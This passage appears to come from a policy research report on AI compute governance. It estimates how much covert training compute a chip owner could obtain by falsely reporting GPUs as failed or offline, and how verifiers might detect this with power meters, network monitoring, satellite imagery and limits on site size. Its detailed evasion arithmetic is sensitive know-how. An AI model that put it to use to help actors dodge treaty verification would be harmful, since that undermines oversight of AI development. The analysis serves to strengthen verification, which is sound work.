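Failures are concentrated in a few machines. On Delta, one type of memory error made up 61% of all GPU errors in the logs, and a single GPU produced 99% of those memory errors. In Lablup's cluster, operators sometimes excluded a server from a job because it was faulty, slow or not trusted. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions.

Kokolis and colleagues looked for such servers systematically and found 24 in the larger of Meta's research clusters (1.2% of its servers) and 16 in the smaller one. Removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%. A faulty GPU was the root cause in only 28% of the bad servers, so the chips in the others may have been fine.

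Failure rates also change over time. The monthly rate on Meta's larger research cluster varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links caused a spike the following summer. Some increases appeared only because new health checks detected faults that had probably been there before. New hardware can also be less reliable at first. Most of Delta's serious memory errors occurred while the operators were still testing the machine.

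Some events take many chips offline at once. Repairing one server normally takes all eight of its chips offline, and Kokolis and colleagues expect GB200 systems to be repaired a whole rack of 72 chips at a time. Delta had eight system-wide outages in the study period, none of them caused by GPU faults. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two and a tornado one.

If chips failed independently, a fleet of 100,000 with a 3% annual failure rate would lose about 3,000 a year, and the total would usually fall within about 110 of that. Outages vary much more than this. Withdrawals may be steadier than outages, because a driver bug or a bad cable can interrupt training repeatedly without breaking a chip, and a server that fails 20 times still has at most eight chips to replace. A defective batch of chips could cause many genuine withdrawals at once, but none of these studies measured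 such a case.

### Low, central and high values

For a fleet of 100,000 chips, the evidence supports roughly these ranges:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual failure rate | 0.5% | 3% | 9% |
| Chips withdrawn per year | 500 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of time offline | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Chips offline at a typical moment | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hours offline per chip per year | 9 | 88 | 438 |

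The low failure rate comes from the probable replacements on Delta. The high rate comes from counting every GPU and memory interruption in the Llama 3 run as a dead chip. The central value is close to both the 3.2% from Meta's later run, before any allowance for resets and repairs, and the 3.6% for Llama 3 after allowing for scrapping. Both figures start from one company's interruption counts, so they don't confirm the central value independently. The true figure for a well-run fleet could easily be 1% or 2%. The range excludes BLOOM's 14% to 27% because a verifier would have little reason to apply the failure rate of one 384-GPU cluster to a modern fleet of 100,000.

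The low value for time offline is close to Delta's measured loss. The central value assumes that a third of faults need a week's repair, and the high value assumes a fleet with frequent faults, nearly all of which need a week's repair. Genuine outages are short, but at the central values they are frequent enough for the fleet to lose 1,000 chip-years of work annually, so a verifier can't ignore them. The 3,000 chips withdrawn during a year would remove about 1,500 chip-years of work that year if the withdrawals were evenly spread, and 3,000 in each full year afterwards.

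At 3%, a company with a million chips would withdraw about 30,000 in an ordinary year, or more than 80 a day, so heavy losses are not rare enough for Shavit's alarm to work. The wide range of estimates is also a problem, because a party could cite the 9% from Llama 3 to get a generous allowance. If its real rate were 3% and the verifier accepted 9%, it could falsely report failures equal to 6% of its fleet each year.

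## How much training compute a given number of false failures yields

The amount of training that falsely withdrawn chips could do depends on how many there are and how long each one works after it leaves the declared fleet. If a verifier accepts an annual failure rate of 9%, the figure people often quote from the Llama 3 run, it would tolerate 9,000 reported failures a year in a declared fleet of 100,000 H100s.

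### From withdrawals to FLOP

Suppose the evader falsely withdraws D working chips a year at a steady pace. After T years it has D × T hidden chips. The earliest has worked for nearly the whole period and the latest has barely started, so the average chip has worked for half of it:

hidden chip-years = (D × T) × (T ÷ 2) = D × T² ÷ 2

An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so:

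hidden compute ≈ (D × T² ÷ 2) × 1.26 × 10²² FLOP

With 3,000 false withdrawals a year, the evader gets 1,500 chip-years in the first year. In the second year, those 3,000 chips run all year and supply 3,000 chip-years, while 3,000 newly withdrawn chips supply another 1,500. The two-year total is 6,000 chip-years, four times the first year's.

| False withdrawals per year (D) | Chip-years after one year | FLOP after one year | FLOP after two years |
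|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 9,000 | 4,500 | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

Even 300 false withdrawals would yield almost twice the strictest limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the first year, and 3,000 would yield almost twice the 10²⁵ limit. The 10²⁷ limit is much harder to reach. With 9,000 false withdrawals a year, the evader would have 6% of the necessary compute after one year and 23% after two.

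In its first year, an evader could match more than half of DeepSeek-V3's training compute with 300 false withdrawals, 90% of GPT-4's with 3,000, and 86% of GPT-5's with 9,000. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The two GPT figures are estimates by Epoch AI. The evader would probably get a better model than these from the same compute, because training methods have improved since they were trained.

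The formula assumes that the owner replaces withdrawn chips and keeps the declared fleet at 100,000. Without replacements, the 9% would apply to a shrinking fleet, and the two-year total would be about 6% lower.

The figure of 1,500 chip-years also assumes that the evader withdraws chips at a steady pace. If it withdrew all 3,000 on the first day of the year, it would have 3,000 chip-years by the end. Whether it could do that without setting off the verifier's alarm depends on whether the alarm counts failures by the year or over shorter periods.

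Diverted chips keep working even if the verifier later lowers the failure rate it accepts. Suppose the verifier learned after a year that 9% was too high and cut the accepted rate to the true one. The evader could add no more chips, but its existing 3,000 would keep supplying 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year until they wore out or someone found them.

### The gap between the true and accepted rates

An evader could make 9,000 false withdrawals a year only if none of its chips really failed. Otherwise:

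D = fleet size × (accepted failure rate − true failure rate)

If the true failure rate is 6%, 6,000 of the 100,000 chips fail in a year and the evader can add 3,000 false failures, which would yield 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the true rate is 8.7%, it can add only 300. At 3%, the central estimate from the fleet data, it can add 6,000, which would yield 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year, as much as Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. At the low estimate of 0.5%, it can add 8,500, which would yield 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

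The yield is proportional to the gap between the two rates, so a small error matters most when they are close. If the true rate is 8.4% instead of 8.7%, the gap doubles. The same error of 0.3 percentage points around a true rate of 3% changes the gap by only 5%.

Each percentage point that the verifier cuts from the accepted failure rate reduces the number of chips the evader can falsely report as failed by 1,000 a year, until the accepted rate equals the true rate. With a true rate of 3%, cutting the accepted rate from 9% to 4% would reduce the first-year yield from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would keep the evader under the 10²⁵ limit for the year, but the yield would still be six times the strictest limit.

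Turning the formula around gives the number of false withdrawals that would be enough to reach each limit:

| Training limit (FLOP) | Chip-years needed | False withdrawals per year to reach it in one year | False withdrawals per year to reach it in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (further training of existing models) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |

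In the example fleet, 160 chips is 0.16% of the total. A verifier relying on failure counts alone would have to set the accepted failure rate within 0.16 percentage points of the true rate to rule out a 10²⁴ FLOP run within a year. The number of genuine failures varies by about that much by chance, so counting failures is not precise enough to enforce this limit. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the tolerance is ten times as large, at 1.6 points. A 10²⁷ FLOP run within the first year would take more chips than the whole fleet contains.

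Rahman gets similarly small numbers for the strictest limit from a simulation of secret training at sites joined only by ordinary internet connections. In it, two groups of 16 H100s pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. These 32 chips are enough because they all work from the first day and use the faster 8-bit arithmetic.

### How long the evader needs

The time an evader needs to reach a compute limit grows with the square root of that limit. Raising the limit tenfold therefore makes the evader wait only about three times as long, and so does cutting the number of false withdrawals to a tenth.

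| False withdrawals per year | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 weeks | 9 months | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| 3,000 | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 9 months | 7.3 years |
| 9,000 | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 months | 4.2 years |

The longest times in the table are unrealistic, because many of the first hidden chips would wear out before an evader hiding 3,000 chips a year reached 10²⁷ FLOP.

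A single run may also stop being worthwhile well before that, because a developer who starts later with better chips, better training methods and a larger budget can overtake one who started earlier. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI, in which the longest sensible run is one divided by the sum of the growth rates of these three factors. This comes to about 4.5 months at recent rates. Rahman puts it at 740 days under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would slow all three kinds of growth.

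An evader limited to the shorter period could not put all its accumulated chip time into one model. With 3,000 false withdrawals a year, a run covering the last 4.5 months of the second year would use about 2,040 chip-years, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a third of the two-year total but still well above the 10²⁵ limit. The evader could use the chips for experiments or other prohibited runs the rest of the time. An agreement that slowed AI progress would remove this constraint, so the full two-year totals would apply.

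The stock of hidden chips grows over time, which makes it easier to find if the chips are together. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to spot a facility reliably once it has roughly 10,000 chips. The evader would pass that size after about 13 months at 9,000 false withdrawals a year, and after more than three years at 3,000 a year. At 300 a year it would have only 600 chips after two years, but it would have passed the strictest limit long before then.

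### What outages add

False outages follow a simpler rule because the chips come back. Each year the example fleet has 100,000 chip-years of time. If its owner reports the chips as offline for 1% of that, the most the evader can gain is:

1% × 100,000 = 1,000 chip-years a year ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The evader would gain this much only if every reported outage were false. If the verifier accepts a 1% outage rate and real faults account for 0.9 percentage points of it, the evader gains 100 chip-years, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If real faults account for only 0.1 percentage points, which data from the Delta supercomputer suggest is possible, the evader gains 900 chip-years.

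Allowing for too much downtime could hide as much compute as allowing for too many failures. If a verifier accepted 5% downtime, the high estimate, when the true figure was 1%, 4,000 chip-years would go undetected each year, or 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly as much as 9,000 false withdrawals would yield in their first year.

The outages can be very short if they are spread across the fleet. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires each chip to be offline for seven hours a year, or about 35 minutes a month. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires 70 hours, still within the 88 hours that a 1% allowance provides. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would require about 7,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. These figures assume that every offline hour is fully used for training, but frequent interruptions would waste some of that time.

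False outages yield more compute than false withdrawals at first, because compute from outages grows in proportion to time, while compute from withdrawals grows with the square of time. If the evader could use the full 1,000 chip-years a year, outages would yield more total compute than 300 annual withdrawals for more than six years, than 3,000 for the first eight months, and than 9,000 for less than three months. So an evader who is in a hurry or faces a strict limit on withdrawals has more to gain from outages.

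The two allowances can be added together, so an evader with 3,000 false withdrawals and 100 chip-years of false outages would have 1,600 chip-years after the first year.

### Smaller and larger fleets

For a given gap between the accepted and true failure rates, the hidden compute is proportional to fleet size. The table gives first-year totals in FLOP, and its last column assumes that every reported outage is false.

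| Declared fleet (H100s) | Gap of 0.3 points | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 9 points | Outages at 1% of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

After two years the withdrawal figures are four times as large and the outage figures twice as large.

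The owner of 10,000 chips needs a fairly generous verifier. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in nine months with a gap of 3 points, but it could not reach 10²⁵ in the first year even if none of its chips ever failed. The owner of a million chips could pass 10²⁵ in a year with a gap of only 0.3 points. It would reach 10²⁷ in 16 months with a gap of 9 points, or in 2.3 years with a gap of 3 points.

The training limits stay fixed as fleets grow, so a percentage of false failures that is safe for a small fleet may be far too high for a large one. It takes 160 false withdrawals to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which is 1.6% of a fleet of 10,000 chips but only 0.016% of a fleet of a million. Existing failure data are nowhere near precise enough to establish the true failure rate to within 0.016 percentage points.

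Some single sites are already several times larger than the example fleet. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equal to 470,000 H100s. With a gap of 3 points, the owner could falsely withdraw 21,000 of these chips a year. They would supply 8.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year, more than the estimate for GPT-5. Without published failure rates for these chips, a verifier would have little basis for choosing an accepted rate.

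### Which assumptions matter most

The next table varies one assumption at a time from a base case. In the base case, an evader has 100,000 H100s with a true failure rate of 6%, withdraws 3,000 working chips over the year, and runs them at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Change to the base case | FLOP after one year | Compared with the base case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| True failure rate of 8.7% | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.1 |
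| True failure rate of 3% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| True failure rate of 0.5% | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 |
| Utilization of 20% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 |
| Utilization of 50% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 |
| GB200 chips, 16-bit | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| Rubin chips, 16-bit | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Rubin chips, 8-bit | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 17.5 |
| 9% of hidden chips fail per year | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.97 |
| Three months' delay before use | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.56 |
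| Six months' delay before use | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.25 |

Utilization of 40% may be too high for an ordinary operator. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% it describes as healthy. Some published figures may also be inflated. The training software for one job on 288 GPUs reported 54% because it had miscounted the model's arithmetic, while the chips' built-in counters showed 26%.

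A verifier that wants to be sure of catching every run has reason to overestimate the evader's compute. Shavit assumes that the evader uses every operation its chips can perform, which would make all the estimates here 2.5 times as large. Real training never reaches full utilization, so these larger estimates are upper bounds for H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

Newer chips change the result more. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) calculates a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic for each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 system, 2.5 times the H100's. NVIDIA advertises twice that speed, but its figure applies only to calculations that skip half the numbers, which the paper excludes from its measure of training speed. A verifier that copied the advertised speed into its register would overstate the hidden compute twofold.

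NVIDIA lists Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit and 35 × 10¹⁵ in 4-bit. If the example fleet consisted of Rubin chips and the evader could train in 8-bit at 40% utilization, 9,000 false withdrawals would yield 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year. That is 99% of the 10²⁷ limit, compared with 6% for the same number of H100s. Training in 4-bit would double the total, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would count 4-bit operations in full too.

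These peak figures may overstate the advantage of new hardware, since faster chips can spend more time waiting for data. If GB200 utilization fell to 16%, 3,000 falsely withdrawn chips would yield no more 16-bit compute than the H100s in the base case.

Failures among the hidden chips have little effect on the evader's compute. If 9% of them failed each year, the evader would lose 3% of its hidden compute in the first year and 6% over two years, because the average hidden chip hasn't been running for long. Even at 27% a year, the worst rate in the training of the BLOOM language model, it would lose only 8% in the first year and 16% over two. A high true failure rate hurts the evader mainly because real failures use up its allowance, leaving room for fewer false ones.

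A delay costs more, especially at first. If every chip sits unused for a time before it joins the hidden run, the evader gets:

D × (T − delay)² ÷ 2 chip-years

Epoch AI assumes that legitimate buyers start using a chip between 1.5 and six months after it is sold, with a median of about three months. An evader that had to move and reinstall its chips might take about as long, or longer. A three-month delay would reduce its compute by 44% over the first year and 23% over two years. A six-month delay would reduce it by 75% and 44%. An evader that could use the chips without moving them would avoid most of the delay.

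The gap between the accepted and true failure rates is the most important unknown. As the true rate for the example fleet rises across its plausible range, from 0.5% to 9%, the number of chips the evader can falsely report as failed drops from 8,500 a year to none. Uncertainty about utilization or delay would usually change the result by a factor of two to four. The chip model and number format can change it by more, but the verifier can read the model from its register and plan for the fastest format the chip supports. It has no such record of true failures, so it has to rely on the owner's reports or test the failed chips itself.

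## Whether chips reported as failed can be used for training

The totals so far count every hour of a falsely reported chip as training time. To train a model, though, chips need power, cooling, a network to exchange results, and enough time running together to make progress. A chip reported as offline is still in the hall, where the verifier can measure most of these. A withdrawn chip can leave the hall, but it then needs another building, server and network.

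### Power and heat

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured about 370 watts from a busy A100. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, found that an idle one draws 63 to 96 watts. The eight chips in a server therefore draw about 3 kilowatts when training and less than 0.8 when idle. If an owner reports a server as down and its chips are drawing 3 kilowatts, the report is probably false. Lower readings are less conclusive because idle power varies, and Kimpson and colleagues treat that variation as room for some hidden computing. Requiring owners to switch broken servers off except during tests would help the verifier.

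*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests putting an electricity meter on the unit that supplies each server and protecting it with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors might also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. They could check the meter readings against the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building, since nearly all of a chip's electricity turns into heat. 1,000 H100s and the equipment around them give off about a megawatt of heat.

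For a chip that is supposed to be off, the verifier only needs to know whether it was running, and meters show this better than they show how much a chip has computed. Their weakness at measuring the amount is a core problem for compute accounting, the attempt to match chip time to declared work. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, and there is no simple way to deduce it from outside.

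Some outages do need the full accounting. If a chip loses only the connection that carries its attestations, it may legitimately continue a declared job at full power. The verifier could then estimate the chip-hours the job needed by dividing its operations by the number an efficient chip performs in an hour. If the verifier assumes 50% utilization and an honest operator achieves 40%, the job would account for only 80% of the chip-hours used, and the other 20% would look suspicious. This method is far too coarse to find a hidden margin of 1%.

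A single meter for the whole site is also too coarse. If 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 were secretly training, they would use about 1% of the power. Kimpson and colleagues wrote software that detects training from the rise and fall in power as chips alternate between heavy computing and lighter communication about once a second. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of hidden runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%, but those runs always made up at least 20% of the computing load. The software would also detect any permitted training at the site. The verifier needs meters close to the servers to check supposedly offline chips.

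### Network traffic

Chips that train together have to exchange data, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices that would intercept this traffic for the verifier. About one in seven faults at ByteDance disconnected a machine. If a machine is reported to have this kind of fault, training traffic from it would contradict the report. With other faults, some traffic could be innocent, because technicians may need the network to diagnose the problem.

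The amount of traffic is a less reliable sign of training than it used to be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a fleet into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users but not the data exchanged in ordinary training. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* warns that some newer training methods threaten this approach because they exchange much less data. A verifier would do better to investigate any traffic from a server reported as offline than to look for unusually heavy traffic.

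### Interrupted training

A run's progress is in the chips' working memory, so its operator must save it to storage before the chips return to their declared work and reload it at the next opportunity. The share of an outage left for training is:

useful share = (length of outage − time to load − time to save) ÷ length of outage

Suppose loading takes ten minutes, the longest restart that Meta reported for 100,000 GPUs, and saving takes five. Training could then use 57% of a 35-minute outage, 88% of a two-hour outage, and almost all of a week-long outage.

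Another reason long outages matter most is that, in the central estimate, week-long repairs account for 84 of the 86 hours that a server is offline each year. Short resets account for the other two, which across 100,000 chips add up to 23 chip-years, or 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a third of the strictest training limit. To report all 86 hours as two-hour outages, an owner would have to claim 43 outages a year for each server instead of the estimated 1.5, and a verifier that counted outages as well as hours would notice. A week-long outage, in turn, gives a power meter plenty of time to show that the chips are running.

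The chips also have to be available at the same time. With 1% of the example fleet offline, about 1,000 chips in 125 servers are available at a typical moment, but the set of servers keeps changing. If each server is offline for a week, about 18 return to service every day and another 18 replace them. An ordinary training run stops when one of its servers leaves, so if each stop lasts ten minutes, the evader would lose about three hours a day, or an eighth of its training time.

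Newer methods reduce this loss. A Google team's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model. A central program merges the copies without waiting for every group, so a failure stops only the group it occurs in. In a simulation of 150,000 chips that each fail once a year, conventional training spent 72% of its time on useful work. That share rose to 88% when training could continue on fewer chips, and to 99% with 16 independent groups. The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones, though the failures were simulated and the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

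Having to change machines constantly would slow an evader down, perhaps by 15% to 50%, but would not stop it. Server-level power meters would be a much bigger obstacle. However, high power use wouldn't always be evidence of training, because technicians often run a repaired chip at full load to test it. If the verifier accepted eight hours of such testing in a week-long repair and the server had to be off for the rest, an evader could still train for about 5% of the outage.

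### Where withdrawn chips would go

A chip reported as dead should draw no power, so using it in its old rack is riskier than using it during an outage. The owner would otherwise have to get it past the site's cameras and exit checks and install it elsewhere.

The evader already has the chips but would need servers, networking and cooling for them. Rahman assumes this equipment roughly doubles the cost of a cluster, so H100s at $25,000 each would need about another $25,000 of equipment per chip. Equipping the 160 falsely withdrawn chips needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year would cost $4 million. Equipping 3,000 would cost about $76 million, which is harder to spend without leaving records.

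Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the outward signs of a computing site change with its size:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | How common this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Rare on a building this small; an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more power |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
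| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10,000 H100-equivalents for reliable detection comes from one program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than a public program. But the figure applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

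Most of the cases here are well below that size. Even at 3,000 false withdrawals a year, an evader would have only 6,000 chips after two years.

Inspectors who did find a smaller site would not have to prove what it was doing, because MIRI's draft agreement prohibits any unregistered site with more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power. To stay within that limit at every site, an evader would need 10 sites for 160 chips, 188 for 3,000 and 375 for 6,000.

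### Training across many small sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange results at every step over connections of 400 gigabits per second or more. Low-communication methods, the best known of which is DiLoCo, give each site its own copy of the model. Each site trains its copy for dozens of steps before combining it with the others and compresses what it sends, so 100 megabits per second can be enough. The main drawback is that the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging many different copies wastes some of the training done on each.

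Rahman simulated two-year training runs on networks of sites that each have at most 16 H100s' worth of computing power. The table shows how much of each network's compute remains after the losses from spreading training across sites. The last column also subtracts a penalty for limited memory, because a site that can hold only a small model trains it on more data than is efficient.

| Sites | Total H100-equivalents | Compute left after distribution losses | Compute left after the model-size penalty |
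|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 80% | 78% |
| 7 | 112 | 60% | 58% |
| 34 | 544 | 37% | 23% |
| 101 | about 1,600 | 26% | 10% |
| 625 | about 10,000 | 15% | 5% |

A network of two sites is nearly as good as a single site, while a network of 625 sites wastes most of its chips. The figures for large networks are much less certain, because Rahman based the model on experiments with at most 16 copies. Every row for 34 or more sites is therefore an extrapolation. The model is meant to be pessimistic about how well the training methods scale, and those methods may improve. The last column is probably too pessimistic, because developers often train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run.

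*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest real test. Contributors who were rewarded for their computing power trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which together have more computing power than 16 H100s. Participants compressed the data they exchanged more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's conventionally trained Llama 2 model of similar size. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%), but Meta had used nearly twice as much training data.

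This shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model at a useful scale. Rahman estimates that the run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half the strictest limit and equal to 38 H100 chip-years at 40% utilization. INTELLECT-1, which Lidin and colleagues consider the strongest previous run, trained a model of only 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s. No published internet training run has come close to 10²⁵ FLOP, so estimates at that scale are based on simulation.

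Slower connections would make training much more expensive. In Rahman's simulation, the hardware needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP costs $31 million at 100 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10. But 100 megabits per second is an ordinary household speed, and Rahman considers it politically unrealistic to restrict everyone's internet access to a tenth of that.

### The memory limit

The simulation also exposed a weakness in MIRI's draft agreement. The draft required owners to register any "covered chip cluster", but defined the term only by computing power. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay within the limit of 16 H100s' worth of computing power and still have three times as much memory as 16 H100s. It could then hold a larger model and lose less efficiency when training is distributed across sites.

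In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second limit, under which a cluster also counts as covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimated that an evader would then need five times as many sites and that its costs would nearly double. Rahman's full paper, published in May, keeps the fivefold increase but estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model by about 50%.

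The change does little about falsely withdrawn H100s, because 16 of them reach both limits at once. It matters more for older chips with slower processors and for chips with extra memory.

MIRI also gives three reasons to expect that the parties would discover a secret network. These are weaker when the chips come from false failures:

- The parties would locate nearly all existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for a secret network. But a falsely withdrawn chip passes this count and disappears from the register later, with an apparently good explanation.
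- A network of tens of thousands of sites needs many technicians, any of whom could report it. An evader aiming for 10²⁴ FLOP in a year might have only ten sites. Staff at the original data center could still speak up, since someone has to record working chips as dead. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies but not against states.
- Inspectors could visit suspicious sites at short notice, and evidence at one site might lead them to the others. They would first need a reason to suspect a site with a few chips and ordinary air conditioning.

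The second and third reasons still matter for a run that needs thousands of chips, because that many chips would require either one conspicuous site or hundreds of small ones. They are much weaker for a run that needs 160 chips.

### How much of each ceiling is left

The next table applies these losses to the first-year ceilings for the fleet of 100,000 H100s. For withdrawn chips, it assumes a three-month delay between removal and use, which alone reduces compute to 56% of the ceiling. It also compares keeping all the chips at one site with dividing them among sites of 16 chips each. Based on interpolation between Rahman's results, dividing them would leave about 50% of the compute at 300 withdrawals a year, 24% at 3,000 and 17% at 9,000.

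| Source | Ceiling (FLOP) | Conditions | Share left | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False outages, 1% of chip time | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | No server-level power meters | 50–85% | 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| False outages, 1% of chip time | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Power meter on every server, power off except for tests | About 5% | 6 × 10²³ |
| 300 false withdrawals | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | One site | 56% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
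| 300 false withdrawals | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Sites of 16 chips | 28% | 5 × 10²³ |
| 3,000 false withdrawals | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | One site | 56% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3,000 false withdrawals | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Sites of 16 chips | 13% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 9,000 false withdrawals | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | One site | 56% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 9,000 false withdrawals | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | Sites of 16 chips | 10% | 6 × 10²⁴ |

The discounts for outages are rougher than those for withdrawals. The 85% assumes that about an eighth of the time is lost to changing machines and a little more to loading and saving. The 50% is a guess at how low the figure could fall if the free servers were far apart in the building's network. None of the figures allows for the chance that the verifier catches the evader partway through.

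Effective compute measures how good the resulting model would be, but all the operations that chips in a scattered network perform count toward the training limit. With 3,000 false withdrawals and small sites, an evader would perform just over the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year without getting the full benefit of that compute. Its model would be somewhat worse than DeepSeek-V3's compute would suggest.

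Scattering the chips across small sites only delays a patient evader. At 3,000 false withdrawals a year, small sites would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute after two years, before any penalty for the model's size. A single site would provide as much after one year.

### Work that suits scattered chips

These discounts apply to training one large model from scratch, which needs more communication than anything else an evader is likely to do. Rahman notes that it is easier to distribute fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Each attempt needs only a copy of the model, so separate sites can run attempts with little communication.

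MIRI's draft limits further training of an existing model to eight chip-years. Sixteen H100s could supply that in six months, and keeping them at one site would avoid the losses from distributed training. Only the delay in putting the chips to use would reduce the compute they supply. Those 16 chips are 0.016% of the example fleet, and satellites and power records are unlikely to reveal a site that small.

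Chips reported as failed could also be used for small experiments. A server with eight H100s performs about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in a week, enough to test a change to a training method on a small model. An evader with 3,000 chips could run 375 such experiments at once, and the servers would not need to communicate with each other. If the experiments led to a method that needed a third of the compute, the evader could do three times as much training with the same hidden chips.

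Work like this can even use chips that really are faulty. A chip that crashes once a week disrupts a run that stops all its chips at every fault, but an experiment on a single server would need only a few restarts. The NVIDIA employee recalled that 60% of returned units were repairable. If 3,000 chips in the fleet genuinely failed each year and the same share could be repaired, as many as 1,800 might work again, although NVIDIA's repairs take place at the manufacturer. These chips would add to those falsely reported as failed, because the verifier has already accepted their withdrawal as genuine.

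## Whether breaking chips on purpose would create more room

A broken chip can't train anything, so an evader who breaks one loses its compute. If the verifier has fixed the accepted failure rate in advance, the evader also loses room to hide working chips, because each broken chip uses up a failure that could have been reported falsely. Suppose 3% of a fleet of 100,000 chips fail in a year and the verifier accepts 9%. The evader can report 6,000 false failures, and breaking 3,000 more chips would halve that number.

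Breaking chips could still help an evader if this year's failures raise next year's allowance, if the evader can repair the chips later, or if dead chips help hide working ones. There appears to be no documented case of an owner breaking AI chips for any of these reasons. The nearest evidence comes from carbon markets, phone repairs and chip smuggling.

### Raising the accepted failure rate

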